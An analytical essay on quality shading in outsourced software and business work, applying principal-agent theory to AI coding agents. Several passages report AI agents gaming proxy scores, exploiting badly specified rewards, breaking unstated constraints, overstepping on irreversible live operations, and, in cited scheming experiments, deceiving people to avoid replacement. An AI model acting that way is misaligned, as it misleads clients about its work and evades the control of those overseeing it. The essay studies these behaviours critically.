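# Quality shading in outsourced knowledge work and what it shows about delegating to AI agents

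## What quality shading is and why delegated work invites it

Quality shading means saving effort or money on aspects of quality that the buyer cannot readily observe or enforce. It can arise wherever one party does a job and another lives with the result, including in home repairs, call centres, prisons and software. Economists study it as part of the principal-agent problem, in which a principal hands work to an agent and cannot fully check what the agent does. "Agent" here means whoever does the work, human or not.

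Suppose a firm's invoicing program crashes whenever a customer's name contains an apostrophe. Someone at the firm writes a ticket, which is a tracked request for one piece of work, and sends it to an outside programmer. The next day the program runs and the ticket is closed. The firm can confirm that in a minute, but without reading the code it cannot tell whether the programmer also wrote an automated test to catch the bug if it returns, updated the documentation, or checked the four other screens that rely on the same code. A programmer who did all this might have spent five hours and one who did none of it three, but their tickets would look the same on the day they closed.

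Part of the difference is what economists call non-contractible quality, meaning quality that the client cares about but cannot specify and prove well enough to enforce. A contract can easily require a test file, but it is hard to write a clause requiring sensible attention to side effects, and proving a breach of that clause would be even harder.

### Outsourcing, offshoring and AI agents

The firm in the example is the client, and the company it pays to do the work is the supplier. Outsourcing is buying work from another company, and offshoring is moving work to another country. A firm can do either, both or neither, and *Business Outsourcing and the Agency Cost Problem* (Geis, 2006) gives examples of each case. A bank that runs one call centre for 100 branches from its New Jersey headquarters does neither. If a separate company runs the call centre for several banks, each bank has outsourced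 but not offshored. Microsoft offshores without outsourcing at its own development site in Hyderabad, and a Western company that buys services from an Indian vendor such as Infosys or Wipro does both.

Outsourcing is the more important of the two for quality shading because it gives control of the work to a company with its own profits to protect. As Geis describes the problem, the vendor controls the activity while the client owns the result. A call-centre vendor decides whom to hire, how to train them and when to replace old equipment. If the staff are rude, the client loses customers. The client can decline to renew the contract over this, but only if it learns how the staff behaved.

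An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, without a person directing each one. Given the apostrophe ticket, an agent would search the code, edit it, run some tests and report the job done. The client would then have a working program, a closed ticket and a report, which is roughly what it had from the outside programmer.

### Two models of why hidden quality slips

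Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, built a model to compare public with private prisons, and its logic fits other contracted work. A client and a contractor agree on a price for a basic service. The contractor can then put effort *e* into cutting costs, which saves c(e) but lowers the value of the service to the client by b(e). The contractor can also put effort *i* into improving the service, which adds β(i), net of the improvement's cost. Neither change breaches the contract. Both sides can observe the changes but cannot prove them to an outsider, so they cannot write them into enforceable terms.

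What happens next depends on who needs whose permission. The contractor controls the operation, so it can cut costs without asking and keep the whole saving. It has no reason to improve quality unless the client agrees to pay extra, and the model assumes that the two then split the gain evenly. The contractor therefore chooses *e* and *i* to maximise

c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i,

while the two parties taken together would do best by maximising

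c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i.

The contractor doesn't count the damage to quality, b(e), when deciding how much effort to put into cutting costs. It keeps cutting until one more unit of effort saves just one unit of money. The joint optimum is a lower level of effort, where the saving from one more unit minus the damage it does to quality equals one. The contractor also invests too little in improvements because it receives half their value.

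None of this is a general case against outsourcing. In the model, an employee needs the employer's approval for either kind of change and so takes the damage into account, but receives at most half of the gain and has little reason to attempt either. Hart and colleagues conclude that contracting out always lowers costs but may raise or lower quality. If cost-cutting does little harm to quality, the contractor is the better choice. Competition can even remove the problem when buyers judge quality for themselves and suppliers compete at every quality level, because a supplier that cuts quality then gets a lower price. The buyer of the bug fix has little of this protection because it cannot judge the missing test.

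*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) describes a different mechanism, which starts with the reward. A worker has several tasks, or one task with several sides to it. The strain of working depends on total effort, so giving more attention to one side makes it harder to attend to the others. If the client can measure only one side and pays for it, the worker shifts attention to that side. The paper's leading example is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking in favour of the narrow skills on the test.

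In the formal model, a homeowner hires a contractor for repairs. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the model assumes that the job is worthless without them. It also assumes that the contractor will willingly do a certain amount of work without a bonus and does not mind how that effort is divided. Under a fixed fee, the homeowner can ask for a sensible division and get it. With even a small bonus for finishing on time, every minute spent on detail costs the contractor money, so effort on detail drops to zero. The best contract therefore pays a fixed fee and no bonus, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

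This strong result depends on strong assumptions, chiefly that effort moves freely between tasks and that the worker starts with some goodwill. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that if working on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, a reward for the first encourages both. This could happen when a programmer finds bugs faster by writing tests. Some evidence from outside software supports the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies of electronics firms by Anderson and Schmittlein, in which the perceived difficulty of measuring individual salespeople's results was the best predictor that a firm would employ its own sales force instead of using independent representatives. The theory predicts this relationship, though the evidence is only correlational.

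A supplier paid a fixed price per closed ticket faces both pressures. It keeps whatever it saves on work the client can't see, and it is paid only for the visible result, the closed ticket.

### What the missing hours cost

Suppose, for illustration, that the programmer costs the supplier $40 an hour, so skipping the two hidden hours saves $80 a ticket. Suppose also that one such ticket in ten later leads to a $2,000 repair for the client, an average loss of $200 a ticket. The supplier gains $80 and the client loses $200, so together they lose $120. The practice can persist because nine times out of ten nothing goes wrong, and the client doesn't find out that the work was skipped.

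Strictly speaking, the example falls outside the model of Hart and colleagues, who assume that the harm from cutting costs never exceeds the saving. They acknowledge that real cost-cutting can break this assumption, as when a prison contractor fails to train its guards, and say that this case is easy to analyse. The two parties together are best off with no such cutting.

The two sides could avoid the $120 loss by bargaining if both could see the quality of the work, as they can in the model. Any payment between $80 and $200 for the two hours would leave both better off, and if they split the gain evenly the client would pay $140. On the bug ticket, however, the client cannot see the quality, so the supplier could take the $140, skip the two hours anyway and be $220 ahead. Quality that the client cannot observe is therefore a harder problem than quality that both sides can observe but no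 court can verify.

Some skipped hours save more than they cost, though. If the test would have saved the client only $30, skipping it leaves the pair $50 better off, and in a competitive market the client could get some of that back as a lower price. The client's goal is to prevent the omissions that cost more than they save, which is more achievable than getting every ticket done to the highest standard.

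### Three causes that look alike from outside

A client who notices a missing test cannot tell from that alone why it is missing. The programmer may have known that the client wanted one and left it out to save time. This is opportunism, which means knowingly serving one's own interest at the other party's expense when this is hard to detect. Or the programmer may have lacked client-specific knowledge, the knowledge of one firm's systems, rules and customers that an outsider must acquire to do the work well. For example, nobody may have mentioned that four other screens use the same code. A programmer who lacks skill may also know all the relevant facts, try hard, and still write a test that would not catch the bug.

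Geis recounts a case in which the motive is unusually clear. The University of California San Francisco Medical Center paid a nearby company to transcribe doctors' notes, under a contract that allowed subcontracting within the United States. The company passed the work to a woman in Florida, who passed it to a man named Tom Spires (possibly her invention), and through him it reached a transcriber in Pakistan. The medical center discovered the chain in 2003, when the transcriber, whose pay had stopped, threatened to put patient records on the internet. Geis counts among the failures shirking, poor supervision, and self-dealing by the Florida subcontractor, who kept the difference in wages. The contract did contain a suitable term, but the medical center couldn't see whether anyone was complying with it.

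Most bad tickets come with no threatening email, so the client has to infer the cause from patterns. Opportunistic omissions should cluster where the client doesn't check, and should become rarer once the client says it will check. Faults from missing knowledge should cluster around details specific to the firm, and better briefing should reduce them. Faults from lack of skill should appear whether or not the client checks that part of the work, and neither closer checking nor better briefing will reduce them much. These are only tendencies, and a client would need a fair number of tickets to see them.

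The causes can also combine. A supplier that assigns a trainee to a difficult ticket to save money is acting opportunistically, even though the trainee is doing his best. An inspector who looked only at the trainee would attribute the problem to lack of skill and recommend training.

### The vendor and the model

An AI agent has the same two layers. Shading could come from the vendor, the company that sells the agent and pays for the computing behind it. It could also come from the model, through habits learned in training.

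An AI vendor can shade quality as other suppliers can. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) describe a user who asks an AI service to summarise medical records. The service routes the request to one of several models, some cheap and some costly, and the user cannot see which. If it picks a cheap one, the user gets less than they thought they were buying, even though the model may do as well as it can, as with the trainee. They note that the vendor's incentives also depend on pricing. Payment per token, the small unit of text by which vendors meter usage, can encourage wordiness, while a flat subscription can encourage a vendor to settle for lower quality to save on computing.

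They also offer a real case. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got worse at complex engineering tasks, and its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to two design changes. One let the model decide how long to think, and the other introduced an effort setting with a middling default. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen read the episode as the provider increasing its profit at users' expense. That reading goes somewhat beyond the facts they give, since the changes were meant to reduce delay as well as token use, and users also want shorter delays. Whatever the motive, the case has the structure that Hart and colleagues describe. The party in control of the operation made a saving without needing the client's consent, and clients bore the loss in quality.

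Outside interests other than profit on computing may also be at work. In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) use the term "shadow principals" for developers, platform providers, advertisers and others whose aims may shape an agent that supposedly serves its user.

An AI agent's tendencies come from training rather than payment. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, so a score based on visible results can strengthen neglect of the rest. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) presents an economic model of a version of this problem. An AI agent divides a fixed computing capacity A between useful services *a* and an unauthorised task *b* that raises a proxy score, so that A = a + b. In the paper's software example, the agent may spend capacity on passing performance evaluations without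 delivering the software that the owner intended. This is close to the problem in Holmstrom and Milgrom, with computing capacity in place of a worker's attention. However, the agent's preference for the proxy score is an assumption of the economic model, not evidence of how often real agents behave this way.

The distinction between vendor and model matters in practice because problems with each need different remedies. A client can hold the vendor to a contract. The model's behaviour depends on its training, instructions and available computing power, and the client can also switch to another model. Either can be at fault alone. A conscientious vendor can sell a model that cuts corners, or a vendor can give a well-trained model too little computing power for the task.

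### Whether principal-agent theory fits an AI agent

Economists developed principal-agent theory for people, who dislike effort and want money. An AI model earns no wage and does not get tired. There is real dispute about whether a client can learn anything about such a system from the theory.

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) argues that agency theory fits AI agents only in part. Bonuses and profit shares work through the agent's self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's observation that building self-interest into them would create the conflicts of interest that agency law exists to solve. Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong problem, because AI agents that fail at new or complex tasks "lack competence, not motivation." He acknowledges that John Hendry made a similar point in 2002 about honest incompetence in human agents,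 so this is partly an objection to the theory in general.

On the other side, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen propose treating an AI agent as if it maximised the user's payment minus the cost of doing the task, with computing as the counterpart of effort. They concede that this rests partly on conflating agents with the companies that provide them. Their argument needs no claim about what goes on inside a machine when it is applied to the provider, but extending it to the model requires the further claim that training instils the provider's commercial goals. Their support for that claim is thin. They cite evidence that language models can understand and react to economic incentives, which does not show that the models have the goal of increasing the provider's margin.

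*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) offers a more modest defence. It argues that the theory requires only a costly action that the principal cannot observe and that makes success more likely. AI agents make such choices all the time, including how often to retry, how much of the stored memory to consult, and whether to ask the user a question. The paper claims only that the agent's policy behaves as if it responded to incentives, and leaves aside whether the system wants anything. This seems sufficient for a client with a bug ticket, because an extra check uses computing that somebody pays for and the client cannot easily see whether it took place.

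Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, base their case on two conditions, unequal information and conflicting goals. Unequal information takes two standard forms. Adverse selection concerns what the principal does not know before handing over the work, such as how good the agent is. Moral hazard concerns what the principal cannot see afterwards, such as whether the agent ran the tests. Both apply to AI agents, which work from files and intermediate results that the client never sees, and Kolt agrees. The evidence for conflicting goals comes largely from experiments about scheming, the covert pursuit of a model's own goals, including simulations in which a model faced replacement. Deceiving people to avoid replacement is alarming, but it is weak evidence about whether a model will skip a regression test in routine ticketed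 work.

Whether an agent has interests of its own may not matter much, since losses can arise without a conflict of interest. According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), divergence between what the principal wanted and what the agent did "does not require psychological self-interest"; a badly specified task, incomplete context or out-of-date memory can be enough. Suppose a client instructs an agent to resolve tickets quickly, and the agent closes them unresolved. No one has cheated, since the client asked for speed and got it, and incentive pay would not fix the problem.

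Such losses will not necessarily fade as models become more competent. Kolt cites work by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who found that more capable agents often exploit a badly specified reward more effectively, scoring higher on the measure and lower on the true objective. The skill that helps an agent fix an unfamiliar bug also helps it meet a target in a way the client did not intend.

On balance, the theory applies to AI agents where it concerns hidden information and to the vendor where it concerns pay. A bonus for tickets that stay fixed would give the vendor a reason to allow more computing per ticket or to train the model differently. If the vendor did neither, the bonus would not change how the model handles tickets.

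## Choosing which tickets to hand over

A client can prevent some quality shading before signing a contract by keeping the tickets whose results it could not judge. Two properties of the work affect this choice. Codifiability is how fully someone can write the steps of the work as rules. When it is low, the supplier has to guess what the client would have wanted, which leads mostly to honest mistakes. Inspectability is how easily and accurately the client can judge the result. Low inspectability lets a supplier save effort without the client noticing.

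### What offshoring clients learned

*Determinants Of Output Quality In Offshore Outsourcing Of Services*, a fieldwork paper written before 2010, covers 196 business processes at 13 firms, measured every quarter for 18 months. Managers said the nature of the work determined how easily and accurately a client could inspect it. They found quantitative and analytical work the easiest to inspect. Work that involved persuasion, interpretation or subjective judgment was expensive to inspect, and clients had to examine a larger share of it to estimate its quality. In the paper's example, a client checking whether a report on a merger or acquisition meets its in-house standards has to do almost as much work as the supplier did to produce it.

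Client managers also said that quality was usually acceptable where inspection was easy, and that the contract's incentives were weaker where inspection was hard. For example, if a client catches only half of the faulty reports, a $100 penalty costs the supplier an average of $50 per faulty report.

The paper's statistical evidence is much less settled. The researchers planned to estimate how the type of work affects the accuracy of inspection, how accuracy affects how much clients inspect, and how both affect quality. In their first results, which they called preliminary, quality was higher where the two firms shared a computer system for monitoring work in progress and where the client had a manager on site. Quantitative processes also improved faster. The paper does not estimate the effect of inspection accuracy on quality, so the claim that easy inspection leads to better work rests on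 the interviews.

Liu and Aron (2015), in *Organizational Control, Incentive Contracts, and Knowledge Transfer in Offshore Business Process Outsourcing*, give firmer evidence on codifiability, from a cross-section of 139 processes and a panel of 21 processes with 36 observations each. More codifiable processes had higher output quality. Codifiability also determined whether the efforts of the client's and supplier's managers were substitutes or complements when both directed the offshore staff. If they are substitutes, an extra hour of the client's supervision adds less when the supplier already supervises closely, whereas if they are complements, each makes the other more useful, and a client that withdraws its managers also wastes some of the supplier's effort. A client therefore cannot assume that a level of supervision that suited one kind of ticket will suit another, but it can reduce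 its own supervision on a few tickets of each kind and see whether quality falls.

*Getting Offshoring Right* (Aron and Singh, 2005), an earlier article for managers, sorts processes by both properties. Where a firm can codify the work and measure its quality, Aron and Singh rate the risk of moving it offshore as very low. Other work has only one of the two properties. An insurer can write down its rules for underwriting, which means deciding whom to insure and on what terms, but it struggles to tell good decisions from bad ones because the events it insures against may never happen. When a firm fills orders, the situations can vary too much for standard rules, but it soon hears about mistakes because customers cancel or send the goods back. For work that is hard to codify, Aron and Singh recommend close supervision. When Ford outsourced the handling of suppliers' enquiries to the Indian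 company Allsec in 2003, it had Allsec's staff work on Ford's premises in Chennai, under Ford managers.

They also describe a case without rules or supervision, in which an American company they call Alpha Corp. hired an Indian vendor to phone customers who seemed likely to leave and offer them fee waivers, upgrades and free financial products. The callers were enthusiastic and were not shading quality, but they did not know what to do when a customer asked for something else. They often put people on hold while they contacted Alpha's supervisors.

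Aron and Singh found no safety advantage in offshoring work that passes in a straight line from one person to the next over work that goes back and forth, though managers tended to expect one. They saw several straight-line processes that could not be offshored because the firms had no good way to measure quality. They advise firms to measure a process in-house for a while before moving it, since a firm that starts measuring on the day it outsources cannot tell whether the supplier does better or worse than its own staff did. The same advice applies to a firm about to give its tickets to an AI agent.

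### Results that a machine can check

A machine can check some properties of software. In formal verification, someone states a property of a program in a mathematical language and writes a proof that the program has it, and a small checking program confirms every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that this makes it safe to take proofs from an unreliable author such as a language model, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker also removes one opening for quality shading, since a valid proof is equally good whether the supplier spent an hour or a month on it.

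Writing such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to look for crashes. The team restated each test as the claim that the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote proofs for 239 of these test programs, and the proof checker Rocq confirmed them.

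A proof of this kind covers only the stated property, because the checker compares the proof with that statement alone. An image library could decode every photograph upside down and still have the property if no assertion in the test concerned orientation. The guarantee also depends on a model of the computer, in this case a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor running Linux with a fixed amount of memory. For the invoicing program with the apostrophe bug, a proof that no customer name can crash it would resolve the original complaint but would not show whether the invoice totals are right.

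The stated property can also be much weaker than the word "verified" suggests. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced another team's method for generating verified code, using Claude Opus 4.7 on 164 short programming problems. The verification tool, Dafny, accepted 99.1% of the samples, but 94.7% of those contained no statement of what the result should be, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a rule or function in the specification. The example in the model's prompt had no such statement either, so the model was not necessarily cutting corners. A missing reference also doesn't prove that a certificate is empty, because a programmer can write a meaningful condition directly into the code.

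Vempaty and colleagues then ran their own system on two sets of Rust programming problems. It rejected any code whose certificate lacked the reference. Even so, 11.5% of the verified samples in one set and 14.8% in the other failed hidden tests. To show how this can happen, the researchers describe a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only a number that is zero or more, the program can return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 and pass verification.

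Practitioners report similar gaps in real verified software. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026), which gives one side of a dispute with the firm Cryspen, reports that the formal specification in a Cryspen encryption library computed a different function from the official standard. Completed proofs would then have shown that the code matched the wrong function. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* acknowledges that bugs keep turning up in the unverified parts around verified components, such as interface code. The programmer kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, ran a verified compression program on many generated inputs and found a memory fault in the runtime of Lean, the language used for the proof.

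Proofs therefore shift the client's effort from reading code to choosing and reading the property. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that specification has become the bottleneck now that AI can produce proofs with little effort. They write for a firm that sells verification services, though the results of Vempaty and colleagues support their argument. The shift saves the client a lot of work when the property is short, like the absence of crashes, but none when nobody can state the property. Wayne (2026) points out in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that verification requires a property to verify.

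### How AI agents handle incomplete tickets

Codifiability matters for AI agents as well, and researchers can test this more cleanly than they could in offshoring, because they can give an agent the same task twice with different instructions. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 practical computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or reporting on access logs. One version was complete. In each of the other six, either the goal, the context (such as which files or data sources to use) or the constraints (limits on what the agent may do) were ambiguous or missing. Five models ran every version in each of four harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools, producing 20,160 runs.

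| Version of the task | Finished the task (%) | Kept to the constraints (%) | Did both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

The last row is the most worrying for a client. Agents that had not been told the constraints finished as often as those with complete instructions, but every finished run broke at least one constraint. A client that checked only the output would have seen a normal success rate. The zero is partly due to the design, because the researchers deliberately supplied tools that reached protected information or went beyond the task, but a real office computer offers many similar opportunities.

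The low scores for missing goals should be read with more caution, because nobody answered the agents' questions and an agent that sensibly stopped to ask what the client wanted was counted as failing. Huang and colleagues estimate that answers would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, still less than half the rate for complete instructions. When the constraints were missing, answers would have raised success only to 3.2%, largely because agents seldom asked.

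AM-Bench is less informative for clients about truly open-ended work, because each task had a right answer that the researchers withheld, whereas a market analysis may have several defensible answers or none. The results measure the harm from leaving details out of a ticket, and a client can avoid some of that harm by including them.

A client choosing tickets for an agent should consider whether a mistake could be reversed, as well as codifiability and inspectability. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five combinations of agent and model on 69 DevOps tasks, which involve deploying and running software. When the target of an instruction was unclear, the agents guessed instead of confirming it. Their caution barely changed with how much damage a mistake could do, and they overstepped most often on live operations that were hardest to undo.

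### Whether easy checking only signals easy work

Work that is easy to check is often easy to do, so clients may have received good work on easily inspected processes because those processes were easy, rather than because inspection discouraged shading.

The offshoring studies cannot rule this out. The fieldwork paper's planned analysis uses a measure of how routine the work is to help predict inspection accuracy, but leaves it out of the equation for quality. If quantitative work is easier to do as well as easier to inspect, the estimated effect of inspection would include the effect of easier work. The planned controls for industry, country, client and supplier would not solve this, because one supplier may handle both easy and hard processes for the same client.

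Firms also do not choose at random which work to send out. *The Task Composition of Offshoring by U.S. Multinationals* (Oldenski, 2011) models less routine tasks as more costly to offshore, because managers at headquarters have to step in when something unexpected happens. *Organizational Learning and Capabilities for Onshore and Offshore Business Process Outsourcing* (Whitaker, Mithas and Krishnan, 2010) found that American firms able to codify their processes were more likely to outsource them. A sample of outsourced processes is therefore likely to lack much of the hardest work, which would tend to hide any link between codifiability and quality. The sample may also include many well-organised clients, which could exaggerate the link if firms that write good rules also manage suppliers well. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

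Another possible bias would weaken the objection. The fieldwork paper defines quality as one minus the error rate. If clients learned of errors mainly through inspection, hard-to-inspect processes would look better than they were, because some of their errors would go uncounted. The true quality gap could then be wider than the measured one.

AM-Bench gives the best evidence on codifiability because it changes the instructions but keeps the underlying task the same. The task's difficulty therefore cannot explain the fall from 76.5% to 25.0%. But the researchers scored every version with the same checks, so the experiment did not test whether easier inspection makes an agent more thorough. Proofs can be very hard to write but easy to check, which shows that difficulty and ease of checking are separate properties. It does not show that checking changes effort.

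A client could test this by sending out a batch of similar tickets and announcing, for a random half, that it will examine every result. If quality depends only on how hard the work is, both halves should come back equally good. Until someone runs this test, the belief that workers try harder when their work can be checked rests on the managers' testimony and on Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory.

The uncertainty matters less for sorting tickets than for deciding whether to pay for better tests. A ticket that is easy to do and easy to check is a good candidate whichever property is responsible. If easiness explains everything, better tests will not make the supplier more careful, but they will still catch faulty work before the client pays for it.

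### Sorting three tickets

A client can sort tickets by asking four questions about each:

1. If the result is wrong and nobody notices for a month, how much damage follows, and can the client undo it?
2. Could a competent stranger do the work from what the client is able to write down?
3. How long would it take to judge the result, compared with doing the work, and what would that check miss?
4. If the whole ticket is unsuitable, can the client split off a part that is suitable?

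The question about damage comes first because its answer can be enough to decide whether to hand over a ticket. Aron and Singh describe a manufacturer whose finance executives were willing to offshore invoice verification but not the management of payment float for suppliers and dealers, where even a few errors would have hurt those firms financially.

Suppose the invoicing program uses an outside library to produce PDF files, and a new version of the library closes a security hole. This dependency upgrade is a good ticket to hand over to an outside programmer or an AI agent. The client can name the library, the version and the copy of the code to change. It can check the result in minutes by running its tests and comparing some sample invoices from before and after, though this will miss faults in features that neither the tests nor the samples cover. It can also go back to the old version.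 Given how agents behave on live operations, the client should let an agent work only on a separate copy and have an employee release the change. The ticket should also tell the agent to stop if the new version would require redesigning part of the program, because that is a different and less codifiable job.

Only some refund disputes are suitable to hand over. Suppose a customer wants $60 back for a kettle that arrived broken, and the shop's policy covers claims made within 30 days with a photograph. If the claim meets those terms, an outsider can settle it and the client can check the payment against the policy in a minute. If the customer writes on day 40 because she was in hospital, the decision takes judgment. The client would have to read the whole conversation to decide whether she was treated fairly, and if she wasn't, she may shop elsewhere without complaining. The sensible course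 is to hand over claims that meet the policy and send the rest to an employee, so that the supplier doesn't end up in the same position as Alpha Corp.'s callers.

An AI agent also needs written limits, since it may otherwise close disputes by paying whatever customers ask. Even with complete instructions, agents in AM-Bench broke a constraint in 1.3% of runs, and a similar rate here would mean about 13 breaches in 1,000 disputes. A cap built into the payment system would stop the expensive breaches.

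The market analysis is the hardest of the three to hand over whole. Suppose the client wants to know whether to start selling in Portugal. An employee who costs $60 an hour would need 20 hours to find out, for a total of $1,200, while an outside firm offers to do it for $500. If judging the report properly takes 16 hours, as the fieldwork paper's merger example suggests it might, the client spends another $960 and ends up $260 worse off. An AI agent might produce the report for $10, for a total of $970 and a saving of $230. But almost all of that cost is now checking, so a client in a hurry will be tempted to use the report unchecked.

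Splitting the ticket works better. Suppose 12 of the 20 hours are spent collecting figures for market size, prices and competitors. The client can hand over that part, require a source for every figure, and have its employee spend two hours checking a sample against the sources. If the outside firm charges $300 for the collection, the client pays that plus $120 for the checking and $480 for its employee to interpret the figures in the remaining eight hours, a total of $900. If an agent collects the figures for $10, the total is $610.

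*Multitask Agency, Modular Architecture, and Task Disaggregation in SaaS* (Susarla, Barua and Whinston, 2010) gives some indirect support for splitting. Using data from 154 providers of online software services, it found that weak financial incentives suited business analytics that depended on knowledge held by both client and provider, because such work is hard to verify. Stronger incentives became more suitable when the provider's interfaces were modular, with clean boundaries between the parts. A table of sourced figures has that kind of boundary, but the recommendation about Portugal doesn't, because it draws on knowledge of the firm's customers and finances and checking it would mean redoing most of the analysis.

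## Writing the ticket and passing on what the firm knows

A client handing over a ticket knows things about the work that the supplier does not. It can teach the supplier how the business runs, so that the supplier can work out the details, or it can write a specification so full that the supplier does not need to understand the business. Both take the client's time. Teaching helps with many tickets, but only while the same people stay on the job. A full specification works with anyone who can follow it, but the client has to do much of the thinking for each new ticket and can write down only what somebody at the firm remembers and can put into words.

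### Six projects from one German company

Dibbern, Winkler and Heinzl (2008) studied both approaches in *Explaining Variations in Client Extra Costs between Software Projects Offshored to India*. They drew on 27 interviews about six software projects that one German financial services company had given to Indian suppliers. The interviewees included managers and team members on both sides.

The researchers wanted to explain extra costs, meaning everything the client spends on delegated work beyond its payments to the supplier. They found four kinds: the time the client spent on specifying and designing the software, on transferring knowledge to the supplier's staff, on coordinating the two teams, and on control, which means making sure the supplier's work met the client's needs. They then rated how much knowledge of this particular client each project required and how high its extra costs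 were.

| Project | Work | Client-specific knowledge | Extra costs | Quality problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTEND | Rebuilding the current-account system | High | High | Yes |
| CORPORATEPAY | New billing system for corporate payments | High | High | Yes |
| INTERCHANGE | Maintaining an old payment platform | Medium to high | Medium to high | Yes |
| SUBSIDPAY | Maintaining a subsidiary's customised payment software | Medium to high | Medium to high | Yes |
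| CORPACCESS | Maintaining two electronic-payment applications | Medium | Low | No |
| WEBPORT | New information portal for corporate customers | Low to medium | Low to medium | Yes |

FRONTEND required the most knowledge of the client, which wanted to merge two current-account systems into one. The old software went back more than 25 years and contained business rules that even the business unit had forgotten. The documentation was enormous but had gaps, and only a few employees understood how everything fitted together. The client had expected the supplier to make sense of the old code with its own analysis tools. When this failed, the client hired two German consultants who had worked with it before, explained far more than it had planned to, did part of the design itself and flew employees to India to help with testing.

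A manager from the business side recalled that the supplier was supposed to do 60 percent of the work but ended up doing 30 percent, leaving the client to do the other 70. The contract had a fixed price, so if this estimate is right, the client got half the share of the work it had expected for the same money.

CORPACCESS went much better than FRONTEND. Most of the work was standard maintenance, such as installing new versions of the operating system, the database and the programming language, and the client could document most of the processes involved. But the projects also differed in other ways. The supplier's project leader and one team member on CORPACCESS had already worked on a related project for this client. CORPACCESS was also the only project in which the client paid for time and materials instead of a fixed price, which gave the supplier less reason to skimp on hours.

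These other differences seem to have mattered, since undemanding work alone is unlikely to explain CORPACCESS's success. WEBPORT required even less knowledge of the client, yet it had somewhat higher extra costs and the client was disappointed with the quality.

A full specification did not remove the need for teaching either. In INTERCHANGE, four outside consultants wrote detailed specifications at the start, but the project manager reported that German colleagues still had to repeat things "one hundred times" to the supplier's team. The manager estimated that only 60 percent of the necessary knowledge was on paper. In CORPORATEPAY, the client eventually took back the lead on every task except programming.

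### Honest ignorance and opportunism

Two theories predict that a project like FRONTEND will cost the client more. Transaction cost economics, which studies the costs of dealing with other firms, attributes the extra cost to the supplier's incentives. A supplier that learns one client's peculiar systems can't use that knowledge for other clients, so it is tempted to learn too little, and the client has to spend time guarding against this. According to the knowledge-based view of the firm, the client would have to spend time even on an honest supplier, because the supplier doesn't understand the client's business.

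Both theories predict that extra costs will rise with client-specific knowledge, so the ratings cannot show which is right, but the interviews can help. The client saw the supplier's staff as highly motivated and willing to learn. It spent more time than expected finding errors because the staff had misunderstood the requirements, and it did not generally suspect them of cheating. Dibbern and colleagues conclude that the extra costs mostly arose without any threat of opportunism.

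Dibbern and colleagues make one exception, for staffing. Many of the suppliers' staff came straight from university, and some suppliers moved experienced people to other clients. The researchers suggest that this may count as opportunism, because the suppliers should have told the client about their staffing before the client signed.

Interviews with a client, though, reveal ignorance better than opportunism. A client soon notices that a programmer does not understand its billing rules, but successful quality shading is by definition hard for the client to see. The fixed-price contracts also gave suppliers a reason to let the client take over some of their work. The study is good evidence that gaps in knowledge can take up a lot of a client's time without any bad faith, but much weaker evidence that the suppliers rarely shaded quality.

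The study has other limits. All six projects came from one client, and the researchers chose them partly because top managers already regarded some as economic successes and others as disappointments. The company kept no record of the hours its employees spent supporting the suppliers, so the researchers rated the costs from what people said. The project managers later agreed with the ratings. The researchers also did not compare the costs with those of similar in-house projects. An in-house team would have had to learn FRONTEND's forgotten rules too, and nobody knows how long that would have taken.

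### What an agent can learn from the code

An AI agent can search and read a large code base in minutes. This would have helped with FRONTEND, but some of what a programmer needs to know is not in any file.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAXIS*, tested how much a coding agent gains from reading the relevant source code. OpenHands, an open-source agent running on the model DeepSeek-V3.2, completed 19.1% of a set of tasks from specialised software projects. When the researchers gave it the source code of every component that the correct solution relied on, its success rate rose by only a fifth, to about 23%.

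In one task, the agent had to set up a search component. Another part of the program put each user's query into a standard template before searching, so the component had to put the stored documents into the same template for the two to match well. The component also had to register its language model in a shared directory, because other parts of the program looked for it there and used a default without warning if it was missing. Nothing in the project stated either rule, and the agent followed neither. Its code ran without an error but failed every test. The agent's record of its reasoning gave no sign that it had noticed any missing information.

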